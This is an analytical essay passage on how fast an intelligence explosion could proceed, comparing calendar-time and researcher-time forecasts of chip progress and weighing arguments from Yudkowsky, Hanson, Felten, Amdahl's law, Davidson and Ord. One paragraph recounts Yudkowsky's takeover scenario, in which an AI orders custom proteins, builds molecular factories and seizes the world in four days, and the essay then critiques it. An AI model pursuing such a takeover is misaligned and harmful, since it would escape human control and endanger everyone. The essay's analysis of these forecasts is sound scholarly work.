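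But a curve can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date, as one of Moravec's borderline cases does. Growth can also follow a hyperbolic curve for twenty doublings before reaching a physical limit. A forecaster who rules out infinite values can conclude that growth must eventually slow, but not how fast it can be before then.

Felten's other argument, which does not depend on infinity, is based on computer chess. For more than thirty years, computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially, while the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly. If designing better machines is like playing better chess, large gains in a machine's intelligence would produce only small gains in its ability to design a successor. Felten models this by making the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence then grows over time T as T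 log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

Yudkowsky replies that, for computer chips, any regular curve of increasing difficulty that prevented an explosion among fast researchers would also imply that human engineers had made slower than exponential progress, which the history of chips contradicts. The mathematics supports him if the subjective hypothesis is true, because the historical record is then R itself, and an exponential R always leads to a finite date. He allows that chips might become harder to improve later, but thinks it would be a strange coincidence if this happened exactly when AI systems took over the research.

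The reply is weaker outside chip design. Felten was writing about intelligence, for which there is no record as regular as Moore's law, and Yudkowsky lists the chess result among the relevant evidence. The reply also relies on a record that includes decades in which research staff grew. Yudkowsky defends only the claim that researchers who could use their results to speed themselves up should improve chips much faster than the old Moore's law. He does not expect a real curve to be even roughly hyperbolic.

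The table gives the forecasts for researchers who run on their own chips and have reached 64 times human speed, assuming a past doubling time of eighteen months.

| | Sidereal hypothesis | Subjective hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time for the next doubling | 18 months | about 6 days (8.6 days if s stays at 64) |
| Progress per subjective year | 1/96 of a doubling, or 0.7 per cent | 2/3 of a doubling, or 59 per cent |
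| Length of a ten-year standstill | 10 calendar years (640 subjective years) | 10 subjective years (57 calendar days) |

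## The causal argument for researcher time

Since the historical record is not enough to decide between calendar time and researcher time, Yudkowsky bases his case for researcher time on what causes chips to improve. *Sustained Strong Recursion* says briefly that our "prior knowledge of causality" may lead us to prefer researcher time. The 2013 paper explains that engineers invent things, build tools for further inventions, propose physical theories, test them by experiment, and write programs that help to design processors. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the rate at which this work packs more transistors onto a chip should be "a function of the engineers" and not of calendar time.

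The argument has four premises:

1. Chips improve because engineers think, test and build.
2. The Earth's movement round the Sun does none of this work.
3. If a law links an effect to something that merely accompanies its cause, the law can fail when the two stop going together.
4. Running the researchers faster changes how much research goes with each calendar year.

The calendar trend can therefore fail once researchers work faster. Yudkowsky concludes that progress will then outpace the trend. This conclusion also assumes that engineers who finish the same thinking, testing and building sooner will have the better chip sooner.

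The assumption that progress depends on researcher time rather than calendar time is hard to deny if everything speeds up together. If researchers, instruments and factories all run at double speed, the same thoughts, experiments and production runs happen in the same order in half the time. Chips would still take eighteen calendar months to double in speed only if the same work produced a worse chip because the engineers finished it early, and nobody has suggested how that could happen. The assumption is less secure if only the researchers speed up, because they then spend part of their time waiting for equipment or doing other work, and no longer go through the old sequence at twice the pace.

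The second premise has a possible exception, since chip makers may have paced their research to meet an agreed schedule. The third is easiest to see in a physical example, which Yudkowsky describes for a different purpose. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the pile had multiplied neutrons by about 0.6 per cent more at each step, the reaction could have grown without these delayed neutrons, and the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could foresee this danger because he understood how the neutrons sustained the reaction, but someone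 who had only the graph would have seen a steady two-minute doubling and had no reason to expect that a slightly larger pile could make it a thousand times faster.

### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky connects his argument to the Lucas critique, a general principle in economics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected to how economists used statistical models to advise governments. They estimated equations from past data and used them to predict the effects of a proposed policy. But the equations summarise how people make decisions, and people decide partly based on what they expect. A new policy changes what they expect, so it changes the equations too.

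His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. In Lucas's version, a firm sees the price of its own product before it learns what has happened to prices in general. When its price rises by more than it expected, it takes part of the rise as a sign of extra demand and produces more. For the whole economy,

output above trend = c × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

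where c is a positive constant. Suppose firms have expected 2 per cent inflation for many years. Output rises in a year when inflation happens to be 4 per cent, so an economist who plots the data finds a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 4 per cent to obtain the extra output, firms come to expect 4 per cent, the difference in brackets falls to zero and the extra output disappears.

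Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating the equations often and adjusting them whenever recent errors all ran in the same direction. But he argued that accurate short-term forecasts under existing policy are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a different policy. Likewise, the success of Moore's law under human engineers is no evidence of how quickly chips would improve if the engineers worked faster.

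The parallel is loose, because Lucas was writing about people whose decisions change when their expectations change, whereas Yudkowsky's engineers just think faster. In a footnote, Lucas treated technological change as a separate source of drift, one that probably has nothing to do with changed decisions. The two arguments share only the principle that a relation between two quantities may depend on a third and may change when the third changes.

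This principle also gives a reason to doubt the subjective law. The research curve R describes the work of people for whom a week of thought took as long as a week of experiment. If thought becomes 64 times as fast and experiments do not, sensible researchers will plan each experiment more carefully and spend longer on the results. Like Lucas's firms, they will have changed how they make decisions, so a subjective year of their research may produce more or less than a year did before. The Lucas critique therefore gives a reason to distrust L = R(t) without showing that L = R(y) is the stable underlying law. The subjective law is most likely to hold in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, where the equipment speeds up too and the researchers have no reason to work differently.

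### Arrow on time as an explanation

Economists had argued about the role of calendar time before Lucas. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Robert Solow and others showed that accumulating machines could not account for the enormous rise in output over the previous two centuries. Better technology had to account for the rest, and in their models it simply improved as time passed, "like Moore's Law", as Geanakoplos puts it in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*.

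In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, first published in 1962, Kenneth Arrow (1971) complained that this left economists with time as their explanation. He accepted that projecting a trend may be necessary in practice, but called it "basically a confession of ignorance". He thought it worse still that a trend in time gives a government that wants faster progress nothing to adjust, such as spending on research or training.

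Arrow replaced time with experience. Geanakoplos reports that Arrow was struck by the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright's 1936 calculation that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe was proportional to N^(−1/3). Labour per airframe falls by about a fifth each time N doubles. The formula does not include calendar time, so a factory that builds a hundred airframes in a month should learn as much as one that builds them in a year.

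Arrow's complaint supports the second premise, but his alternative, production experience, is a rival to researcher time as an explanation of progress. If chips improve mainly because factories gain experience making them, faster researchers will speed up progress only to the extent that factories also make more chips per year.

### Minds a million times as fast

In an imaginary dialogue in the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tests the calendar law against an extreme case. Speaker A, who trusts only the measured curve of transistors per year, asks who has ever measured the "difficulty" of improving a chip or the "knowledge" it takes. Speaker B replies by describing minds that run a million times as fast as human ones. They would complete a year of thought in about 31 seconds, and all the years of thought between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. B asks whether A's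 best estimate is still that these minds would take 1.5 orbits of the Earth around the Sun to produce their next generation of computers.

If the calendar law holds, a doubling would still take eighteen months, even though these faster minds would experience that as about five times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Anyone who rejects this as absurd accepts that the eighteen months depend on how fast the researchers think.

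But B asks only whether the answer is still eighteen months, so someone who replied "seventeen" would also have given up the calendar law. B specifies a year of *internal* thinking, which does not have to wait for the outside world, whereas much of chip making does. The example is also a poor guide to smaller speed-ups, because it is much easier to be confident that a million times the speed would make some difference than to judge what twice the speed would do.

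### Difficulty that rises with ability

Ray Kurzweil told Yudkowsky in 2001 that superintelligent machines would keep Moore's law on its old schedule, which suggests a way to defend the use of calendar time. Yudkowsky took this to imply that chips would become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. He also supplies an argument that Kurzweil did not make. Moore's law has continued through many generations and several types of hardware, whereas nobody has any experience of superintelligent machines. A cautious forecaster might therefore start from the trend and assume that the machines' abilities will be consistent with it.

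The difficulty of the next chip depends on physics, materials and what engineers already know, not on how fast the engineers think. Two teams with the same chips and knowledge therefore need the same amount of work for the next doubling, even if one works at human speed and the other thinks and runs its equipment 64 times as fast. If the doubling takes eighteen months of work, the human-speed team finishes in eighteen months and the fast team in about nine days. For the fast team to take eighteen calendar months, it would have to need 96 years of work for a step that takes the human-speed team a year and a half.

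Difficulty could still rise for all researchers as the technology advances. Suppose each doubling of chip speed starts to need twice as much work as the one before, just when researchers begin to run on their own chips. Their speed then rises exactly as fast as the difficulty, so they stay on the old trend and have chips about a thousand times as fast after fifteen years. Human engineers facing the same problems would have chips only about eight times as fast by then. Anyone who looked at the graph would see Moore's law continue without a break and might conclude that progress depends on calendar time, although the trend continued only because the researchers got faster.

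Kurzweil could therefore be right about the graph even if the causal argument is sound. The argument compares fast researchers with human engineers who start from the same point, so it implies a visible break in the trend only if the human engineers would have stayed on it. Yudkowsky states his claim conditionally, saying that if the old forecast assumed human engineers, faster ones should beat it. He also thinks such a well-timed rise in difficulty would be a strange coincidence, but that is a separate judgement about R.

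### Measured trends and unobserved causes

Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's kind of reasoning. He favoured what Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the "outside view" in 1993, which means predicting an outcome from the outcomes of similar past cases. The alternative, the inside view, is to reason through the details of the case. In experiments, the date people finished their Christmas shopping last year predicts when they will finish this year better than their own estimates do. If they first picture where and how they will shop, their estimates become more optimistic and less accurate.

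In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson wrote that it is "easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms, accounts, theories, and abstractions." He wanted people to test new abstractions on familiar subjects, where they can tell whether the abstractions help, and to use only proven ones for the distant future. A measured trend meets this standard much better than an unmeasured "difficulty curve" for chips.

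However, Hanson's own outside view does not support the calendar law. He counts four times when growth suddenly sped up, with the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From the intervals between them, he infers that another acceleration may already be due. He expects it to take a few years at most and to leave the economy doubling every week to every month. The world economy now takes roughly fifteen years to double, so this would be at least 180 times as fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky thus agreed that old growth rates need not last, but disagreed about whether to estimate the new rate from earlier accelerations or from a theory of what causes them.

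Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works for Christmas shopping because one Christmas is much like the next. He expected it to work less well for something that differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, and he thought minds that can speed themselves up differ in this way. He took forecasters' disagreement over which past cases to use as a warning sign. Kurzweil used Moore's law, Hanson used the earlier accelerations, and someone in an online discussion used beliefs that a new world was coming, which have been wrong every time so far.

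He also thought Hanson's predicted doubling times were more precise than anyone's knowledge could justify, though he admitted that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious way to argue. He conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that theorists can go wrong in many ways when they postulate curves nobody can observe directly.

Hanson's criticism is stronger against "difficulty" and "knowledge" than against researcher time. Hours of research are as concrete as calendar years, and a company could count them from its timesheets. The hypothesis L = R(y) also doesn't need a separate measure of difficulty, because R already combines how hard the problems were with how good the engineers were at solving them. Nobody has observed research at s = 64, but this gap in the evidence affects both hypotheses, since the calendar law also makes a prediction about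 researchers at that speed.

### Factors missing from the 2008 model

Hanson raises a different problem, which is that the 2008 model omits the usual components of growth models, such as the number of workers, the stock of capital (machines and factories, for example) and the share of output that people invest in more capital. Yudkowsky's equation has only research time and chip speed.

Hanson was also unsure what "recursive" meant in the essay. If Yudkowsky meant that growth accelerates, it was an open question whether sped-up researchers would be recursive. If he meant a loop in which several things help each other grow, such loops can exist without acceleration. Yudkowsky answered that he meant taking an existing curve y = F(t) and rewriting it as dy/dt = F(y). Whether the rewritten equation describes a real industry depends on the causal argument and the missing factors.

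These factors matter little in the thought experiment, where the whole economy speeds up together, but they matter a great deal if only the designers speed up. Factories then take as long to finance and build as before, and the designers soon have more designs than anyone can manufacture.

Five years later, Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about Hanson. Hanson's model of an economy of uploads included rapid growth in their number but left out faster, larger or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky thought these would matter more than numbers, and inferred that Hanson expected little from them. In reply to a draft of the paper, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a formal model did not mean he thought it negligible, and that models usually have to neglect something important. Yudkowsky accepted this but said that these omissions made Hanson's estimates predictably too low.

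By the same test, the 2008 model errs in both directions. It leaves out the time and money that factories need, so its growth is too fast if those don't speed up. It also leaves out the extra copies of researchers that cheaper computing would make affordable, which makes its growth too slow.

### Faster tools and faster engineers

Another objection is that engineers had been getting faster all along. The blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes this case against Yudkowsky's picture of human engineers working at a constant speed. Their genes may have hardly changed in a century, but their education, machines, software and networks have improved greatly, and Moore's law is the product of all of these. The post quotes Bo Dahlbom's remark that "you can't do much thinking with your bare brain." On this view, an intelligence explosion is already under way. As in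 Finney's objection, the trend already includes feedback from faster computers, and one might expect the trend to continue when machines take over more of the work.

Yudkowsky had tried to answer this objection in 2008 with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998 or 2018. He thought it was badly wrong to expect engineers with the old computers to add only as many transistors per year as Intel had managed in 1998, or engineers with the future computers to double chip speed every 1.8 months. He guessed that little would change, because he believed that Intel's engineers were rarely short of computing power and that the company spent far more on salaries and factories than on computing.

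In the comments, he wrote that if different computers changed Intel's progress tremendously, feedback from chips to engineers could explain why the trend was exponential. If they made only a small difference, the trend needed another explanation. He suggested that each doubling of computing power might be worth about the same to customers, so Intel spent whatever was necessary to achieve the next one. One commenter asked where a "fractional" effect ended and a "tremendous" one began, and did not see how to draw the line in a realistic model.

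The former Intel engineer who expected design cycles to run hundreds of times faster on future computers also explained why. The speed of a chip depends on its critical paths, the chains of operations that take longest to finish. Engineers find these with physically realistic simulations, and a better simulation lets them leave a smaller margin for error. Intel could not easily replace one fast computer with many slow ones, because few people could write programs that ran well on many processors. He thought Intel would have had to design very cautiously with much less computing power, and that with much more it would have tried radical designs, such as chips that calculate with probabilities.

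He was less sure about the overall effect on Moore's law. To be conservative, he assumed that faster computers would not speed up manufacturing research, which determines how many transistors fit on a chip. Intel could then redesign chips with the same number of transistors hundreds of times as often, but this made little economic sense. If manufacturing research did speed up in proportion, the Moore's law curve would become much steeper. Yudkowsky said he had not known that Intel depended so heavily on simulating the physics of its chips.

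Tim Tyler, whom Yudkowsky had quoted as believing that Moore's law was already recursive, thought the experiment changed too little. He agreed that Intel's chips do little for Intel directly. But they help programmers write software that Intel later uses, other firms design the rest of Intel's computers, and people around the world put information online that Intel's employees read. Replacing only the computers inside Intel would leave most of this help in place.

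The thought experiment therefore has no agreed answer, and Yudkowsky's guess may well have been too low, but his conclusion about faster engineers can still hold. Suppose Moore's law continued mainly because tools improved, and that progress would otherwise have slowed as the problems became harder. At each level of technology, engineers running at double speed would have the same tools and face the same problems as human engineers. If their tools keep up with them, they would finish the same work in half the time, however much of the past progress was due to better tools.

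The share of time an engineer spends waiting for simulations matters more if the simulations don't speed up along with the engineer's thinking. An engineer who waits for most of the day would then gain little from thinking twice as fast. The former Intel engineer's account weakens Yudkowsky's claim that chips feed back only slightly into chip design, but it also gives a reason to expect less from faster thought alone.

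In a post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson gives a historical example of using tools to improve tools. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson argues that this is because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

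Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips." Each invention made him only slightly better at inventing, he argued, and the gains were too small to keep the process going. Engelbart does differ in this way from the researchers in the thought experiment, but Hanson's explanation also applies to a fast team. If the team depends on small insights from thousands of people elsewhere who still work at human speed, it will use up those insights long before it runs out of time to think.

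### How much faster

The causal argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. If researchers who run s times as fast make progress s^a times as fast, for some constant a, then the sidereal hypothesis is a = 0 and the subjective hypothesis is a = 1. Values in between describe an industry where faster researchers help but something else limits progress. For research of the old kind, a should not exceed 1, because even speeding up everything in the industry by a factor of s would only get the same work done s times as fast.

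The table shows how long chips would take to double in speed if they take eighteen months with human researchers.

| Exponent a | Researchers at twice human speed | At 64 times | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sidereal) | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 0.1 | 17 months | 12 months | 4.5 months |
| 0.5 | 13 months | 2.3 months | 13 hours |
| 1 (subjective) | 9 months | 9 days | 47 seconds |

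The four premises and the assumption that earlier work brings earlier results rule out only the first row. In the second row, progress does depend on the researchers' speed, as Yudkowsky says, but doubling that speed from the human level would shorten each doubling by little more than a month. If the researchers ran on their own chips, their speed would still become infinite in the formula, but after nearly 22 years instead of 26 months.

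Yudkowsky was "happy to concede" that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. But the premises don't support even his claim that research should go "substantially faster". Premise 1 lists thinking, testing and building as causes of better chips, but not how much of the time each takes. The exponent would be much higher in an industry where thinking takes nearly all of the time than in one where building does.

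The premises also do not determine the form of R. Yudkowsky infers from the history of chips that R is exponential, but a reader could accept every step of the causal argument and still expect the curve to flatten. In that case, faster researchers would reach the flat part sooner and gain little afterwards.

The value of a can also change as people speed up. In an industry where people wait for one another far more than for machines, the first doubling of everyone's speed might almost double the rate of progress. By the twentieth doubling, thinking would take almost no time, and a further increase in speed would save almost nothing unless the equipment had also become faster.

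## Delays that faster thinking does not shorten

Suppose chips double in speed every eighteen months when humans design them, and the researchers spend 80 per cent of that time thinking and 20 per cent waiting for experiments, instruments and factories. The thinking takes 14.4 months and the waiting takes 3.6. If the researchers start to think ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the thinking takes about 1.4 months, but the waiting still takes 3.6. Chips now double in speed about every five months, so research goes only about 3.6 times as fast.

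Let the thinking share f be the fraction of a research cycle, at human speed, that faster thought would shorten. When researchers think s times as fast, each cycle takes f/s + (1 − f) of its old length, so research runs

1 / (f/s + 1 − f)

times as fast as it did. If f is 0, this equals 1 at every speed of thought, which is the sidereal hypothesis. If f is 1, it equals s, which is the subjective hypothesis. The two hypotheses are therefore the ends of a single model.

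If thinking takes up a fraction f of the research cycle and waiting takes up the rest, faster thinking can speed up research by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). For f = 0.8 the limit is 5, and the doubling time falls from 18 months towards the 3.6 months spent waiting.

| Thinking share f | Pace at s = 2 | Pace at s = 10 | Pace at s = 64 | Ceiling | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
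| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.97 | 2 | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5 | 3.6 months |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 15 | 20 | 27 days |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 39 | 100 | 5.5 days |

At twice human speed, it makes little difference whether f is 0.95 or 0.99, but at high speeds that difference changes the ceiling by a factor of five. Predicting very fast research therefore requires knowing f very precisely.

Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from running a program on more processors when some of its steps must follow one another. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, traces the law to the critical path, the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. In research, a delay matters only if somebody needs the result before going on. Suppose the engineers think for eighteen months, and a factory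 makes their test chips alongside them for 3.6 of those months. Thinking five times as fast makes the research five times as fast, but thinking any faster gains nothing because the chips still take 3.6 months. The ceiling is the same as before, but the researchers reach it at a much lower thinking speed.

If the researchers run on the chips they design, s equals the chip speed L. Starting from L = 1, the time they need to reach a given speed is

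t = (18/ln 2) × [f(1 − 1/L) + (1 − f) ln L] months

The first term is the time researchers spend thinking, which never totals more than 26 months, and the second is the time they spend waiting, which grows by the same amount with every doubling. For any f below 1, speed therefore no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, as it does in the pure subjective model. With f = 0.8, chips are 64 times as fast after three and a half years and a million times as fast after nearly eight. The calendar law would take nine and thirty years to reach these speeds, and the pure subjective law would reach both within 26 months. Growth speeds up at first and then settles into an exponential five times as fast as the calendar law's.

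### Faster instruments

These figures assume the waiting never gets shorter. If instruments and factories run m times as fast, the pace becomes 1/(f/s + (1 − f)/m). For researchers who think at ten times human speed, with f = 0.8, doubling the speed of the instruments and factories raises the pace from 3.6 to 5.6, while doubling the speed of thought instead raises it only to 4.2.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay has a separate curve, R_sm, for sensors and manipulators. In 2013 he noted that these tend to improve more slowly than computers. If that continued, he wrote, fast researchers would soon spend their time waiting for clumsy robotic hands.

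Slow improvement in instruments could still be enough for an explosion. If instruments double in speed once for every three doublings of chip speed, the wait shrinks by about a fifth with each doubling of chip speed, so the waits for infinitely many doublings add up to a finite time. With f = 0.8, the formula reaches infinity after 36 months instead of 26. Whether it reaches infinity thus depends on whether the wait has a minimum length, and hardly at all on the wait's current share of the cycle.

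One way to make machines faster is to make them smaller. Sandberg notes that the response time of many physical systems is proportional to their size. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, uses the same relation to work out which bodies would suit "ems", his word for uploads. An em that runs a thousand times as fast as a human would find it natural to control a robot body about two millimetres tall, because the limbs could keep up with its thoughts.

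But a smaller machine cannot always do the same job. Astronomers need large mirrors to study faint galaxies. Sandberg describes a related problem with fast sensors. A sensor that takes a thousand times as many readings per second collects a thousandth as much light for each, and at high enough speeds random variation drowns out the signal. Communication cannot get much faster either, because signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least a fifth of a second, which is more than two days for someone who thinks a million times as fast as a human.

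Yudkowsky gives an economic reason to expect faster equipment. Nobody can buy faster brains for human researchers, so there has been little point in paying for equipment that outpaces them. If thought sped up and equipment became the bottleneck, investment would move to equipment. He concedes that building equipment takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, and compares this delay to the delayed neutrons that slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

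He then argues that the delay might still be short in calendar time, because a civilisation of fast thinkers would get everything it could from existing data and look for the quickest route to better tools. In his example, an AI orders custom proteins from a commercial laboratory and builds molecular factories from them. Some of these laboratories deliver within 72 hours. In his scenario, the AI takes over the world in four days, which include twenty thousand subjective years of waiting for proteins.

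The example works only if almost every step succeeds the first time. With a 72-hour wait per round, ten rounds of trial and error take a month however fast the AI thinks, and a hundred take most of a year. Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology to follow soon after a purely computational solution to protein structure prediction. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold now predict protein structures very well, and molecular factories have not appeared, though no superintelligence has tried to build them.

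### How much of research is thinking

The share of research time spent thinking varies greatly between fields. Particle physicists depend on accelerators that take years to build, and Yudkowsky sees no obvious way for faster-thinking humans to speed up their field. He suggests that doubling the speed of every astronomer might achieve little because telescope time would still be limited. He allows that *smarter* scientists might learn more from existing data or ask better questions.

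Theoretical mathematicians wait for almost nothing, so their f is close to 1. If waiting were the main constraint on the other sciences, mathematics might have advanced much further than they have. Yudkowsky asks whether it has, and suggests that perhaps no other human achievement is as deep as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He leaves the question open, and it seems hard to settle without a common scale for proofs and experiments.

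He argues that equipment does not limit most areas of research, because most labs leave their instruments idle at night. Observatories and accelerators are exceptions, since they schedule every minute of their equipment's time.

One reader of the paper objected online that computers in their lab ran optimisation programs all night, but agreed that people caused most of the delay. The reader guessed that about one week in each month was spent waiting for code to run, which would make f roughly three quarters and the ceiling about 4. This is one person's impression of one lab, but it is at least an estimate of the right quantity.

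The argument from closed labs also confuses two ways in which equipment can limit research. A lab can have too few instruments, or its experiments can take a long time to run. A lab that closes at night has spare capacity, but its experiments may still be slow. For example, a biologist who goes home at six may leave a culture that needs three weeks to grow, whether or not anyone is in the building.

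Even where Yudkowsky is right about human researchers, his conclusion may fail for faster ones, because faster thinking alone can shift a field's bottleneck from thought to equipment. With f = 0.8, people spend a fifth of each cycle waiting. Waiting takes up half of the cycle at four times human speed and 71 per cent at ten times.

Other people can also cause delays. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant in an interaction sets its pace, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with one another. If AI systems do half of the thinking in a project and humans do the other half, an f of 0.8 becomes 0.4 in the formula. The ceiling drops from 5 to 1.7, even though the experiments take no longer.

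### Chip factories

Chips start as wafers, thin discs of silicon that typically spend weeks or months in the factory going through hundreds of processing steps one after another. Manufacturers can work on thousands of wafers at once, but this does not finish the first one any sooner. Yudkowsky points out that no factory could run a process with a million successive steps, because it would take too long and cost too much, whereas a processor runs a million steps in less than a thousandth of a second.

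How this affects f depends on how many trial runs the engineers have to make in sequence. If a run takes three months and each doubling of chip speed needs one run, the engineers spend three of every eighteen months waiting, and faster thinking can make research at most six times as fast. If each doubling needs four runs, each based on the results of the last, they spend twelve of every eighteen months waiting, and research can be at most 1.5 times as fast.

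Fast engineers would have good reason to make fewer trial runs. At 64 times human speed, a delay of one calendar month gives an engineer more than five subjective years to check a design before sending it to the factory. Engineers could also test many designs in a single run instead of one after another. The thinking share measured among human engineers would then understate what fast engineers could achieve. These savings must have some limit, since engineers make trial runs to learn what they could not work out in advance.

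Building a chip factory takes far longer than making a wafer in it, which is one reason the AI in Yudkowsky's rapid scenario starts by improving its own software.

### Training runs

Training new AI models, which means adjusting their internal parameters on very large amounts of data, also delays software research. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that a training run for a leading model typically takes about three months and that leading models come out one to two years apart. If research and training took turns, training would take up between an eighth and a quarter of each cycle, so faster research could speed up progress at most four to eight times.

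Unlike a culture in an incubator, a training run gets shorter when algorithms improve. If a better algorithm needs half as much computation to produce an equally capable model, the company can finish the run in half the time. But the company gives up some progress by shortening the run, because it could have used the same amount of computation as before to train a more capable model.

In Davidson's middle estimate, retraining makes each speed-up take about 20 per cent longer to arrive, though progress still accelerates. AI systems that had taken over the research would need to double the efficiency of their software about five times before software progress ran twice as fast. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling. The delay is proportionally largest in the most explosive scenarios, because if one doubling would otherwise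 have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two.

He also ran a spreadsheet simulation, in which retraining made a much bigger difference. The table gives the months until software becomes infinitely good in the model, for different assumptions about how many doublings of software it takes to double the pace.

| Software doublings per doubling of pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
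|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The results differ because the runs get shorter at different times. In the first calculation, companies automate research gradually and shorten their runs as they go. In the spreadsheet, full automation arrives suddenly, while the first run still takes 30 or 100 days. Davidson concludes that software is unlikely to go through the whole explosion in less than ten months unless runs have become much shorter beforehand or researchers find large improvements that need no new run. Such improvements include better prompts, better use of tools, and ways to operate a finished model more efficiently.

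Both calculations assume that a company can keep shortening a training run by spreading it over many processors. If some training steps must happen in sequence, Amdahl's law applies to training as well, and Davidson accepts that retraining could then slow an explosion much more.

Experiments can cause delays too. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) treat the computation needed to test new algorithms as a second obstacle, alongside training time, and argue that AI researchers might find ways around both. Real-world data may be another obstacle. If an AI system needed millions of examples of every job before it could do them all, collecting them might take years or decades. Forethought examined this objection separately and doubted that it would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

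### Generation time

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, builds a general theory of such delays. In each cycle of the feedback loop, an AI system improves some part of AI technology, and a better system then takes over. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time. The differential equations of Moravec and Yudkowsky treat improvement as continuous, whereas Ord counts separate steps, where the nth step takes a time Tₙ and adds a finite amount to the system's ability.

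If ability grows in steps of finite size, it can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many steps happen before that date. If each step takes a month, only twelve fit into a year, so ability is still finite at the end of the year, however much each step adds. Ord proves that ability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the step times T₁, T₂, T₃, … have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum.

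Yudkowsky's series of 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on satisfies the condition on time because it adds up to 36 months. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit. Ord compares two loops to show how little the size of the gains matters. In the first, the nth step takes a time 1/n and multiplies ability A by 2^A, but ability never becomes infinite in a finite time. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to ability, which still becomes infinite in a finite time.

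In the thinking-share model, if researchers upgrade once per doubling, the generation time after n doublings is 18 × (f/2ⁿ + 1 − f) months. When f is 0.8, it falls from 18 months towards a minimum of 3.6. Ord thinks real feedback loops very likely have a minimum of this kind. These loops currently take from seconds, for redesigning the scaffold (the software that manages a model's prompts and tools), to months, for improving the main phase of training. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Each of the shortest loops improves only a small part of the whole, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly while everything else stays the same.

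Ord predicts that if each step multiplies ability by a constant factor, growth will go through four phases. Ability grows exponentially while humans do all the research. As AI systems take over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually ability levels off as it approaches some upper limit.

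The high-speed exponential phase assumes that each trip round the loop improves ability by the same factor. But researchers at 64 times human speed would experience a 3.6-month wait as 19 years, and they might use the time to prepare larger improvements. If each trip brought two doublings and later three, growth would keep accelerating, even with a fixed generation time. Ord's theorem rules out only reaching infinite ability in a finite time. When each step adds an amount proportional to the square of current ability, growth is still far faster than any exponential.

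Early data would be little help in telling which of these paths research was on. For researchers who run on their own chips, the continuous formula gives a first doubling time of 13 months if f is 1 and 14 months if f is 0.8. Ord likewise warns that monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent would not show that ability was heading for infinity by a finite date. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would reveal more about any approaching limit.

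Progress could still be very fast even with a minimum generation time. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade. In the thinking-share model, a tenfold speedup requires f to be above 0.9.

### An economy that doubles every month

*The Age of Em* describes a society in which thought has sped up but much of the physical world has not. The book's *Introduction* estimates that the em economy might double every month or so, while a typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human. Such an em would experience about 83 years each month. The economy would grow about 180 times as fast as today's by the calendar, but less than a fifth as fast in the ems' own time.

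Neither pure hypothesis gives this result for economic growth. The em economy would still double every fifteen years if growth depended only on calendar time, and every five and a half days if it depended only on the ems' subjective time.

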